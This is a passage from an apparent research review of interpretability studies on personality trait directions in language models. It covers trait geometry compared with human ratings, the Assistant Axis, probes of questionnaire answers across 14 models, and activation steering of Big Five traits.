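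The median correlation was 0.328 over all 385 traits, and 95% of the characters had a positive correlation. The median was 0.403 on the 195 traits that had matched the human data best. Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* had a correlation of 0.77 on those traits.

These are profile correlations, however, so a model that produced the same profile for every character could still partly match most of them. The researchers' shuffling test doesn't rule this out, because it scrambles the average profile along with the individual differences. They give examples of good matches for both heroes and villains, which a single profile would be unlikely to produce, but they chose those examples. A better test would check whether a character's dialogue matches that character's ratings more closely than it matches other characters' ratings.

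Qwen may also identify Michael Corleone from his famous lines, which appear all over the internet, and draw on what people have written about him. The failures suggest that recognition isn't the whole explanation, since Aladdin is famous too and his profile came out wrong. His clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, but people see him as a spontaneous goof-off. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold, although people rate him as a warm companion. Denny Crane, a declining lawyer in *Boston Legal*, speaks confidently and came out as focused and precise.

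Geng and colleagues conclude that the method picks up how a character talks, which in fiction often differs from who the character is. This explanation fits all three errors. But in two of them, the method rated the character as more studious or precise than people do, and a bias toward rating every speaker that way would produce the same errors.

The researchers acknowledge two larger limits. They studied a single model, and they didn't test whether Qwen uses these directions when it writes.

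### Competence and warmth

The researchers used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the 385 directions vary most. The first axis explains 37% of the variation. It runs from traits such as ignorant, vague and lazy to traits such as knowledgeable, precise and diligent, and the researchers interpret it as intellectual competence. The second axis explains 22% and separates warm, friendly and forgiving from cold, unfriendly and vengeful.

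In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found these two axes, an intellectual and a social dimension, by analysing people's judgments of which trait words go together. Later psychologists called them competence and warmth. The two maps still had a Mantel correlation of 0.614 after the larger axis was removed from the model's directions, so their match doesn't depend only on that axis.

We can also compare the model's axes with the axes in ratings from the same character quiz. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) lists those axes and the share of the variation each accounts for.

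| Axis | In people's ratings | In Qwen's directions |
|---|---|---|
| First | Weak and incompetent to powerful and capable (24.4%) | Ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise (37%) |
| Second | Safe and virtuous to dangerous and corrupt (20.4%) | Warm and kind to cold and cruel (22%) |
| Third | Serious and predictable to playful and unpredictable (14.6%) | Under 10% |

The first two axes are similar and come in the same order, although the human version of competence includes power and the human version of warmth is more about morality. The third axis is much more prominent in people's ratings. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Beauregard and colleagues used 464 scales, including some that Geng's team excluded, and analysed ratings instead of directions.

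### Why one study finds five dimensions and another two

The number of dimensions depends partly on the data the researchers chose. The GPT-4 stories differed along five traits because the researchers told GPT-4 to vary those five, and the adjectives covered each trait equally. The quiz scales are not balanced in this way. Many describe whether a character is good or clever, so these qualities account for much of the variation, and other traits merge into the large axes. For example, "joyful" versus "miserable" lies mostly along the warmth axis, although a Big Five questionnaire would relate it to neuroticism or extraversion.

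The number of dimensions also depends on where researchers stop counting. Competence and warmth together explain 59% of the variation in Qwen's directions, but it takes 21 axes to reach 90%. Geng and colleagues also calculated a participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the variation effectively fills. It equals five if five axes share all the variation equally. Their result of 5.16 isn't evidence for the Big Five, because a few large axes and many small ones can give the same ratio as five equal ones.

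Human data can be described at several levels too. When Cutler and Condon reanalysed the human adjective ratings, the first two or three dimensions hardly changed as they extracted more (the earlier and later versions correlated above 0.90), while the fourth and fifth added detail. They also found that rotation, a standard step that spreads the variation more evenly across the dimensions, makes the smaller Big Five traits more prominent. Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues found six main dimensions in the character ratings (*Archetypometrics*) and observed that these cover the Big Five.

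The two results therefore don't conflict. Five axes describe how traits are arranged in more detail than two do, and both numbers depend on the method as well as the model. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), for example, directions fitted to Big Five scores were largely separate from one another, but almost at right angles to the directions along which the activations varied most.

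### The Assistant Axis

Geng and colleagues expect other models that learn from human language to develop similar axes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *The Assistant Axis*, which maps roles as well as traits in three larger models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, teenager, ghost and hive, with five different prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main axes.

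A small number of axes described most of the differences between roles. It took 4 axes to account for 70% of the variation in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first axis was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other.

Lu and colleagues then located the default assistant, the character a model plays when nobody asks for another. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the assistant was 0.03 from the end of the first axis, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end of the others. The first axis, along which the roles differ most, therefore roughly measures how closely a role resembles the assistant. The researchers also defined an Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles, and it pointed in much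 the same direction as the first axis.

The design may have made this axis larger. For some roles, the models played the part fully in some replies and still called themselves an AI in others. The researchers averaged these two kinds of reply separately, so some of the variation they analysed was the difference between speaking as an AI and not. But they found a similar first axis when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, without this division. Traits that suit an assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, were at one end, and traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other.

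That axis resembles the one Geng and colleagues call competence, which runs towards precise, knowledgeable and diligent. Both might partly measure how far a reply departs from the way an assistant normally writes. If so, some of what looks like the human competence dimension in Qwen would come from the model's usual role. The rest of the map doesn't depend on this, because it still matches people's ratings after the first axis is removed. In Lu's Qwen and Llama models, the second trait axis was analytical versus intuitive and the third was accessible versus erudite, while Gemma's were somewhat different. So larger models share a good deal of structure, but their leading axes aren't simply competence and warmth.

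The axis seems to predate assistant training. When Lu and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Gemma's replies through its base version, the first axis in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original. Because the tuned model wrote the replies, this shows that the base model already distinguishes them in much the same way, not that it would write them.

The assistant's position on such a map also differs from what a model reports about itself. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales from the character quiz. The closed models' self-ratings followed the human pattern of which traits go together. The open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, gave noisier self-ratings that contradicted each other. A model can apparently have an orderly map of other people's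 traits even if it describes itself inconsistently.

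## Comparing internal structure with answers in fourteen models

If a model's internal trait structure shapes its answers, models with a more human-like structure should also reproduce the human trait pattern better in their answers. Testing this requires more than one model, so Hsu and colleagues compared 14. For each model, they measured the correlations in its answers and the geometry of its trait directions. For nine of the models, they also trained probes on the activations just before an answer.

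### Each questionnaire in turn as the only input

The human data come from 272 Taiwanese university students, aged 17 to 32, who answered 114 items in Traditional Chinese. The items belong to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales.

| Questionnaire | Items | Subscales |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 28 | Perspective taking, fantasy, empathic concern, personal distress |
| Mood | 20 | Positive affect, negative affect |
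| Peace of mind | 7 | One score |
| Big Five | 10 | The five traits, two items each |
| Self-construal | 24 | Independent self, interdependent self |
| Life satisfaction | 5 | One score |
| Loneliness | 20 | One score |

Liu's models always started from Big Five answers, whereas Hsu's team used each questionnaire in turn as the only input. In one round, a model receives a student's 20 answers about loneliness and predicts that student's answers to the other 94 items, with a separate prompt for each item. In another, it receives only the five answers about life satisfaction. The seven rounds give the researchers predictions in both directions for every pair of questionnaires, such as life satisfaction from loneliness and loneliness from life satisfaction.

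The fourteen models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (1B, 3B and 8B) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B). The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters, the settings that training adjusts. The researchers gave both versions the same plain-text prompts, so that any difference between them would come from the extra training and not from the prompt format. All the models are small by current standards, and the largest has about a seventeenth as many parameters as Qwen3-235B, one of the models in Liu's study.

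### Slopes in the answers

Correlations were weaker than the human ones in small models and stronger in large models. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the amplification slope was 0.52 at 0.5B, 0.64 at 3B, 1.41 at 7B and 1.53 at 14B. The Llama slopes rose from 0.53 at 1B to 1.35 at 8B. Instruction-tuned versions had slopes that were on average 0.22 higher than those of their base versions.

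The shared-input account predicts this rise, because models that use the student's answers better should exaggerate more. The small models' predictions may simply vary mostly for reasons unrelated to the student, so a low slope isn't evidence that these models are more realistic.

Structural alignment also increased with size, reaching 0.81 for Qwen 14B Instruct (an R² of about 0.65). Liu's much larger models had an R² above 0.88, although with different questionnaires and people. To see how high alignment could reasonably go, Hsu and colleagues randomly split the students into two halves 2,000 times and compared the halves' correlations. The halves usually matched each other better than the largest base models matched the full sample.

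The mismatch may come partly from the human respondents being students in one country, while the models learned from text about many kinds of people. The models exaggerated more on subscales that vary between cultures, such as peace of mind and independent self, than on more stable ones. But the relation between those two subscales accounts for much of the difference, so this is weak evidence about culture. A proper test would need matching samples from several countries, since translating the prompts wouldn't change the human pattern.

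### The geometry of the trait directions

To extract a direction for loneliness, the researchers gave a model a complete set of 114 answers, with every loneliness item at the maximum and random answers to the other items. A second prompt set the loneliness items to the minimum. Under each prompt, the model answered 20 open questions on subjects such as how the person spends a weekend. The researchers repeated this with ten sets of random answers, then subtracted the average activations for the low prompts from those for the high ones.

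The random answers avoid the main problem with the famous characters in the 385-trait study. A prompt with high loneliness has a random level of life satisfaction, so the prompts contain no information about how the two are related in people.

The Mantel correlation with the human matrix was 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct. It was close to zero for the smaller instruction-tuned models and at most 0.14 for any base model. Geng and colleagues found a closer match in Qwen 7B Instruct, but they compared 385 traits with ratings of fictional characters.

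The highest correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each model's layer after seeing which one best matched the human data. When they used the layer nearest 60% of the way through each model, the correlation fell to 0.51 for Qwen 14B Instruct and 0.29 for Qwen 7B Instruct, and stayed at 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct. Qwen 14B Instruct still had the clearest human-like structure.

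Similar wording explained very little of the match. When the researchers controlled for how similar the items were in meaning, no model's correlation fell by as much as 0.03. But they measured similarity with general-purpose embeddings, which often fail to distinguish opposites, so the control may have missed some of the wording's effect.

The prompts may also be flawed. The published procedure sets all of a subscale's items to the maximum and mentions no exception for reverse-worded items. One of the two Big Five items for each trait is reverse-worded, so if the procedure was followed literally, the prompt would describe a "highly extraverted" person as strongly agreeing with both an extraverted and an introverted statement. Such contradictions would blur the directions and make a human-like pattern harder to find. They can't easily explain the 0.66, but they might have hidden some structure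 in the other models.

Across the 14 models, more human-like geometry went with higher slopes in the models' answers (r = 0.68, p = 0.008). The correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.69, after controlling for model size, and fell to 0.55 after also controlling for instruction tuning. It was 0.90 among the seven instruction-tuned models and 0.17 among the seven base models.

The correlation is much weaker evidence than it would be if the 14 models were independent. A base model and its instruction-tuned version share most of their training, and models in one family share data and methods. Only three models had clear human-like geometry, and all three are large and instruction-tuned. Anything else that large instruction-tuned models do better, such as playing a role consistently, could produce the same correlation.

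### What probes could read before an answer

The third measurement uses the same task that produced the models' answers. When a model has one questionnaire in its prompt and is about to answer an item from another, the researchers record the activation at the last token. They train a ridge regression to predict the student's real answer to that item from the activation, and test it on students left out of the training data. They then calculate the correlations between the predicted scores and compare these correlations with the human ones, which gives a probe slope. The table shows seven of the nine models.

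| Model | Mantel correlation of trait geometry | Answer slope | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | About 0 | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 0.42 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.70 |

The probe slopes range only from 1.38 to 1.77, while the answer slopes range from 0.52 to 1.53. Hsu and colleagues call the difference between a model's two slopes readout attenuation. It was 0.95 for Qwen 0.5B Instruct but only 0.24 for Qwen 14B Instruct. They now use the term only for this measured gap, although the name suggests that all the models contain similarly strong trait structure and that small models lose much of it when they answer. In an earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference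 ICML, they concluded that differences in output "primarily reflect how these representations are read out", but they dropped that claim from the later version.

The more cautious wording is right because a probe trained on real students' answers can learn by itself how the traits are related, an advantage the model lacks. This would explain why the correlations from the probe on Qwen 0.5B Instruct matched the human pattern at 0.73, even though that model's own trait directions did not show the pattern.

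The probe also predicts decimals, whereas the model answers in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the probe's predictions, its average slope across the nine models fell from 1.60 to 0.71, below the average answer slope of 1.01. For Qwen 14B Instruct, rounding reversed the gap, leaving the probe's slope at 0.97 and the answer slope at 1.53. But rounding puts a probe at a disadvantage because its predictions tend to stay close to the average, and 2.8 and 3.2 both become 3. Neither the rounded nor the unrounded comparison isolates what happens when the model produces an answer.

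A fairer way to get decimals is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The researchers tried this with Qwen 14B Instruct on 50 students. The slope rose from 1.40 to 1.50 with one form of the prompt and from 1.33 to 1.34 with another, so answering in whole numbers seems to make little difference in that model. The gap is much larger in small models, but the researchers didn't run this check on them.

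The activations contain information about the particular student. When the researchers randomly reassigned Llama 8B Instruct's activations to different students, the probe slope dropped from 1.70 to 0.25. We would expect this because the student's answers to one questionnaire are in the prompt. A regression fitted directly to those answers would be a useful comparison. If it predicted the other questionnaires as well as the probe did, the activations would add nothing to what is already in the prompt.

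Other researchers have found information inside models that is missing from the models' answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes a study in which probes recovered the opinions of different social groups better than the answers did.

### A control with no language model

Hsu and colleagues ran the probe method on artificial data to find out how much the method itself raises the slopes. They generated 272 imaginary people whose 16 scores followed the correlations among the students' scores. They used random weights to turn each person's scores into a long list of numbers, added noise, and trained the probe on these lists as if they were activations. No language model was involved, and an accurate method should give a slope of 1.

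| Signal relative to noise | Slope found by the probe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03–1.11 |
| 3 | 1.07–1.16 |
| 1 | 1.14–1.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.30–1.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.39–1.56 |

The method found nearly the right pattern every time, with Mantel correlations of at least 0.97, but it always exaggerated how strongly the scores were correlated. The exaggeration grew with the noise, probably because a probe that can barely detect one score relies on others correlated with it, which makes its predictions more alike than the real scores. With a lot of noise, this effect alone gives slopes as high as those of some real models.

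The researchers then estimated how much of each model's slope came from the method. They couldn't measure the noise in the activations directly, so they used the reliability of each model's trait directions as a stand-in. The estimated slope from the method alone was 1.11 for Qwen 14B Instruct and 1.48 for Qwen 3B Instruct. Subtracting these estimates left 0.66 for the 14B model and about −0.1 for the 3B model. On average, the probe slopes exceeded 1 by 0.60, and the method accounted for 0.33 of that 0.60.

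The adjusted slopes still correlated with the answer slopes at 0.88 across the nine models, compared with 0.91 before the adjustment. But the adjustment helps to produce this correlation, because it subtracts less from models with more reliable trait directions, and larger models tend to have more reliable directions. The adjusted slopes of Qwen 14B Instruct and Qwen 3B Instruct differ by about 0.75, and roughly half of that gap arises because the researchers subtracted different amounts from the two models.

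The control also makes the probe's task easier than it is with real activations. The artificial activations contain some trace of all 16 scores, but a real activation can reflect only the questionnaire in the prompt. A student's loneliness answers, for example, contain no information about the part of their life satisfaction unrelated to loneliness. Predicting from this narrower information should exaggerate the correlations further, so the control probably underestimates how much the method exaggerates them. A closer control would put only the input scores into the artificial activations, and it might remove the rest of the excess.

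After these checks, the probes still show that even small models' activations preserve enough of a student's answers to help predict other questionnaires. They don't show that the models exaggerate the relations between traits internally.

### Why base models are a puzzle

Qwen 14B Base and Qwen 14B Instruct had similar slopes in their answers (1.28 and 1.53), but the base model's trait geometry was much less human-like (0.13 versus 0.66). This suggests that a model can exaggerate human correlations without having human-like geometry.

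The base model may exaggerate less than its slope of 1.28 suggests. That figure is an average over the seven input questionnaires. When the researchers analysed all 16 subscales together, the model's slope was near the upper edge of the range they found between two random halves of the students. Even so, the base model reproduced a good deal of the human pattern, though its trait directions showed little sign of it.

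One possible explanation is that the base model reaches its answers by connecting statements directly, such as those about loneliness and life satisfaction, without trait directions arranged like human traits. Instruction tuning could then organise this knowledge. Hsu and colleagues suggest that training a model to meet human preferences and play consistent roles might align its trait directions with human traits as a side effect, but they haven't tested this.

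The other explanation is that the method misses structure that base models have. A model can answer a questionnaire item with one number, but the geometry test requires it to reply to open questions as the person in the prompt. After 114 answers and a question about weekends, a base model might write more questions or drift to another subject. The average activation would then contain little about the person's traits.

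Tests where models only read text suggest that the method matters. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) had base and instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models read the same short stories about 171 emotions. At each of three sizes, the two versions had almost identical patterns of similarity between emotions (agreement above 0.99, where 1 is identical).

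In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found something similar for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. They extracted directions from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts. All seven base models, including Qwen 2.5 14B, already distinguished posts about each concern. In Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction tuning weakened all five distinctions, whereas Hsu's team found clearer trait geometry in the instruction-tuned version.

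Reading tests have a weakness too, because much of the structure they measure can come from the words in the text. Hollowell divided the stories into two sets with different topics and matched about 88% of the emotions between the sets using word counts alone. The near-identical geometry in base and instruction-tuned models may therefore partly reflect the stories' vocabulary.

Results also differ between model families. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), the base version of Llama 8B hardly grouped texts by emotion, even though it only had to read them, and the instruction-tuned version grouped them more clearly. In Gemma 9B, the base version had the stronger grouping. So instruction tuning may really have organised some of the models in Hsu's study. A pattern found in two families also may not hold in others.

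A direct test would be to extract the trait directions from Qwen 14B Base's activations while it reads replies written by Qwen 14B Instruct. Lu and colleagues used this approach with Gemma and found nearly the same main axis in both versions. If the human-like geometry appeared in Qwen 14B Base too, the near-zero result would mostly reflect how hard it is to get a base model to act out a trait. If it didn't, the case that the base model produces its answers in a different way would be stronger.

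### Whether the models only filter noise

If noise filtering were the whole explanation, correcting the human correlations for random error should bring the slopes down to 1. Hsu and colleagues found corrected slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 for models of 7B or larger, which they argue complicates the noise-filtering account.

These figures come from comparing seven whole questionnaires, which gives only 21 correlations. The researchers also applied the correction to the subscales, leaving out, in stages, those with low reliability (Cronbach's alpha).

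| Scores compared | Pairs | Corrected slopes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 | 0.79 |
| Subscales with alpha of at least 0.60 | 62–66 | 0.78–1.05 | 0.92 |
| Subscales with alpha of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 | 0.94 |
| Subscales with alpha of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 | 1.30 |
| Seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19–1.39 | 1.26 |

Hsu's team trusts the last two rows most. They point out that alpha is unstable for a scale with only two items, and that alpha was between 0.30 and 0.60 for four of the Big Five traits. Dividing by such low values probably makes the corrected human correlations too strong and the slopes too low. This is a good reason to distrust the first row, but the third row leaves out all four of those traits and still has a mean of 0.94.

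The last two rows have problems too. The fourth depends on only five subscales and ten correlations. The fifth uses a single reliability for all ten Big Five items, which cover five different traits, so it's hard to say what the correction means. The third row is closest to Liu and colleagues' method, which also used a separate alpha for each scale or subscale, and it agrees fairly well with their result of around 1. The two studies therefore conflict less than the range of 1.19 to 1.39 suggests.

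Hsu and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. Liu's design starts only from the Big Five, while theirs includes relations between many other traits. They suggest that the remaining exaggeration may come from those relations. Liu's data give little support for this, because Gemini's slope was almost the same for relations among the other scores as for relations with the Big Five.

The rotating design could also matter because some of its inputs contain very little information. When a model receives only five answers about life satisfaction, its best predictions of all other traits depend on much the same score. If shared inputs cause the exaggeration, slopes should be higher when the input is life satisfaction than when it is the Big Five. Reporting the slope for each input questionnaire separately could test this.

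A less prominent result in Hsu's paper is harder to reconcile with pure noise filtering. Across the 14 models, the typical regression line predicted a correlation of about 0.10 where the human correlation was zero. Removing random error can't produce this offset, because correcting for attenuation leaves a correlation of zero unchanged. Ideal predictions from shared inputs wouldn't produce it either, at least for correlations between an input and a predicted score, because an unrelated input would get no weight.

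The models must therefore add something of their own. Hsu and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that models tend to agree with statements and reverse scoring doesn't fully cancel this tendency. For example, a model that sees many high ratings in a prompt might give higher ratings in general, which would create small positive correlations between unrelated traits. The researchers haven't tested these explanations.

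A study of 263 Lithuanian employees also casts doubt on the idea that simulated answers are human answers without the noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models profiles of real employees and had the models complete questionnaires about work. They then fitted prediction formulas to the simulated answers and tested the formulas on real people. These formulas had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone, while formulas fitted to real answers reached 0.28. If the models had only removed noise, the formulas based on their answers should have worked much better.

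Getting people's average answers wrong can alone produce a negative R², so this doesn't prove that the relations between the answers were wrong. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also point out that models' answers can agree with each other too well, which makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. This could explain the high alpha that Liu's team took as a sign of low noise.

### Exploratory steering runs

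Hsu and colleagues also changed the models' activations to see whether their answers would follow the human pattern. For each subscale, they took a direction from a regression that predicts students' scores from activations, and added different amounts of it just before the model answered. They measured how much the ratings moved on all 16 subscales. For example, adding the loneliness direction should lower ratings of life satisfaction and raise those of negative affect. The researchers removed general effects first, so a direction that simply raised every rating wouldn't count as a success.

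In one run with Llama 8B Instruct, the changes in the ratings correlated with the human pattern at 0.28 (p = 0.009). But the researchers had fitted these directions to real students' scores. Loneliness and life satisfaction are related in the students, so the regression can build some of that relation into the two directions, which could account for part of the match.

The directions from the geometry experiment don't have this problem, because the researchers extracted each one without using the students' scores. With these directions, the correlation was 0.14, which could easily have come from chance (p = 0.216). This run included only the nine most reliable directions, so it had less power to detect an effect. Together, the two results neither confirm nor rule out a selective effect.

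Other runs were inconsistent. Another run with the same Llama model gave a weaker effect than the first. Some of the strongest effects were in Llama 3B Instruct and Qwen 3B Instruct, which had almost no human-like geometry. The researchers used the same range of steering strengths for every model, although a given strength may be large for one model and tiny for another.

Even a strong result wouldn't show that the model relies on these directions when it infers a student's life satisfaction from their loneliness. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that the features a probe picks out need not be the ones that drive a model's behaviour. The researchers split a probe for truthfulness into many smaller features and removed some of them from the model's activations. Removing the features that best matched the probe changed the model's behaviour about a third as often as removing features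 chosen partly by how active they were.

To test whether a model relies on its loneliness direction, researchers would need to remove the direction while the model predicts a student's life satisfaction from their loneliness answers. If the model relies on the direction, its predictions should then depend less on how lonely the student is, while predictions from unrelated answers should stay about the same.

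## Changing trait directions to test whether they matter

Models with more human-like trait geometry also tend to give more human-like answers, but a third factor, such as skill at playing a role, could produce both. Steering avoids this problem because the researcher runs the same model on the same prompt and changes only its activations, so any consistent shift in the answers is caused by that change. Hsu and colleagues' exploratory steering runs gave mixed results, but other researchers have used steering as the main method of their studies.

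### What a successful push leaves open

Adding a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to reach its answers. Very different directions can also have the same effect. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of an activation's two numbers. Adding (1, 0) then has exactly the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that this happens whenever some changes to an activation leave the output the same, at least for small changes. They also compared directions that two methods had found for the same attribute. For positive sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were largely opposite (cosine −0.54), yet the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.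 This comparison is weaker evidence than the proof, because the outputs would also match if neither direction had much effect.

Removing a direction is a better test than adding one of whether the model depends on it. *The Steerable Self* compares adding and removing directions for the Big Five in small Llama models. Adding a direction raised the trait scores judges gave the output by about 25% at the best layer, but removing one had no reliable effect. So the directions could change the output, but the models didn't clearly depend on them. However, removing a direction would also have little effect if the model was expressing little of the trait to begin with.

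### Persona vectors

Most of this work uses some version of persona vectors, a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) describe it in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the researcher starts with a plain-language description of a trait and has the model answer questions under two sets of instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies, much like Geng and colleagues' trait directions.

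Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a few traits, including sycophancy (flattering the user) and hallucination (making things up). Zeng and colleagues extended it to 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They had gpt-oss-20b rate all the replies, including its own, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10.

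Of 19 general traits, including the Big Five, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. All nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as being goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly brings out behaviour that training hasn't already made the default. A ceiling effect explains part of this pattern, because a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points.

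### Directions fitted to trait scores

Persona vectors compare only the two extremes of a trait. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells used regression instead, so that intermediate scores also counted. They worked with one model, Llama 3.3 70B:

1. The model answered the 50-item IPIP questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explained every answer.
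2. The explanations went into a new prompt as a description of the character, and the model answered ten general questions in a manner consistent with it.
3. For each trait, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, then fitted a regression that predicts the score from these averages.

This gave five directions with little overlap. They also cleanly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end, even though these adjectives were not part of the questionnaire.

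To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. As they raised the strength of the extraversion direction, the model's choices switched in steps from introverted to extraverted. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, the model chose extraverted statements at every strength. Steering also made little difference to open-ended replies, such as an account of a difficult decision, although the researchers judged these by reading them rather than scoring them.

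Llama supplied the scores, the descriptions and the activations for this study, and no person rated the characters. The directions therefore show how Llama's activations relate to its own scores. If Llama rates Tony Soprano as more agreeable than viewers do, the agreeableness direction will contain the same error. Each description also came from the same replies as the scores, which makes the scores easier to recover. The researchers checked that the scores fell within the range of real people's scores, but not that they were right for each character. Human ratings were available for such a check, because the characters come from the online quiz that Geng and colleagues used.

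### Calibrated steering

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, got much stronger effects in open-ended answers. They argue that earlier studies often used the wrong steering strength. Activations are far larger in some layers and models than in others, so a strength of 1 might be overwhelming in one layer or model and negligible in another.

For each trait, the researchers collected 500 first-person statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. They ran each statement through the model as if it were the model's own reply and averaged the activations for each set. One unit of strength is half the distance between the two averages, which makes strengths comparable across layers. They then raised the strength one unit at a time until the model's text stopped being fluent.

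The experiments covered 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and used short scenarios. In one, the model comes across children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog and must say what it would do. GPT-5.1 scored the answers for each trait from 1 to 5. The comparison method was Personality Prompting, an established way of inducing a trait through the prompt alone.

Steering beat prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4% on a measure that combines how far a method can raise and lower the five traits. Prompting beat steering in the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma. Steering barely worked in the smallest Gemma, and the researchers left that model out of the later comparisons. In the other 13 models, prompting and steering together did best.

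Steering had an advantage in this comparison. The researchers searched for the best layer and strength for every trait, apparently using the same scenarios, but they don't describe a similar search for the prompts. Some of the smaller margins, such as 9.0 against 8.6 out of 10 for Qwen3-4B, might disappear if the prompts were tuned as carefully.

The results also conflict less with those of Frising and Balcells than they seem to. Blas and colleagues changed the activations at every token of the reply, and the effect weakened when they changed only every second token. Frising and Balcells changed them once, at the end of the prompt, which may be enough to influence a choice from a list but not a long answer. When Blas and colleagues combined prompting with steering, both always pushed in the same direction, so their success doesn't show that steering can overcome a prompt that describes the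 opposite personality.

### Side effects on the other traits

If a language model's traits were arranged like people's, we might expect steering one trait to move the others as it would in people. Blas and colleagues based the human pattern on a personality model that groups the Big Five into two broader factors. Stability combines conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and roughly describes how well people keep their emotions, relationships and goals in order. Plasticity combines extraversion and openness, and describes how readily people seek out new people and ideas. Traits within a factor should rise and fall together, except that neuroticism should move in the opposite direction to conscientiousness and agreeableness.

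The researchers steered each trait up and down at ten strengths and scored all five traits each time. They counted a pair of traits as matching the human pattern only if the signs were right in all four cases (each trait steered up and down).

| Pair of traits | Expected relation | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Same direction | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Opposite directions | 9 |
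| Extraversion and openness | Same direction | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Opposite directions | 1 |

Of the 52 cases, 24 matched, and no model matched on all four pairs. Blas and colleagues suggest this may point to a gap between what the models have learned and human psychology.

The rule is strict, since one wrong sign out of four counts as a failure. Some cases also lacked data because the researchers used only trends that were roughly linear (R² of at least 0.75). This selection makes the sizes of the correlations uninformative, because any two trends that follow the steering strength so closely must correlate at 0.5 or more, positively or negatively, even if one of the traits barely moved.

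The human pattern is also an uncertain guide to what steering should do, because it describes differences between people rather than the effects of changing one person. Suppose poor sleep makes people both irritable and disorganised. Agreeableness and conscientiousness would then correlate across people, but making someone more agreeable without improving their sleep wouldn't make them more organised. A model could therefore represent the human correlations accurately and still fail this test.

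In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) measured how far the other traits move when one is steered. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, had them answer interview questions based on a Big Five questionnaire, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers from 1 to 5. Because the five trait directions overlapped, they also tried adjusting them to be exactly at right angles. The table shows Llama's results after this adjustment. Each number is the score with the trait steered up minus the score with it steered down, so the largest possible effect is 4.

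| Steered trait | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 1.88 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Openness | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 2.44 | 2.89 | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −1.38 | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 |

Steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. In Ministral, before any adjustment, steering neuroticism moved extraversion by 1.2 points but neuroticism itself by only 0.7.

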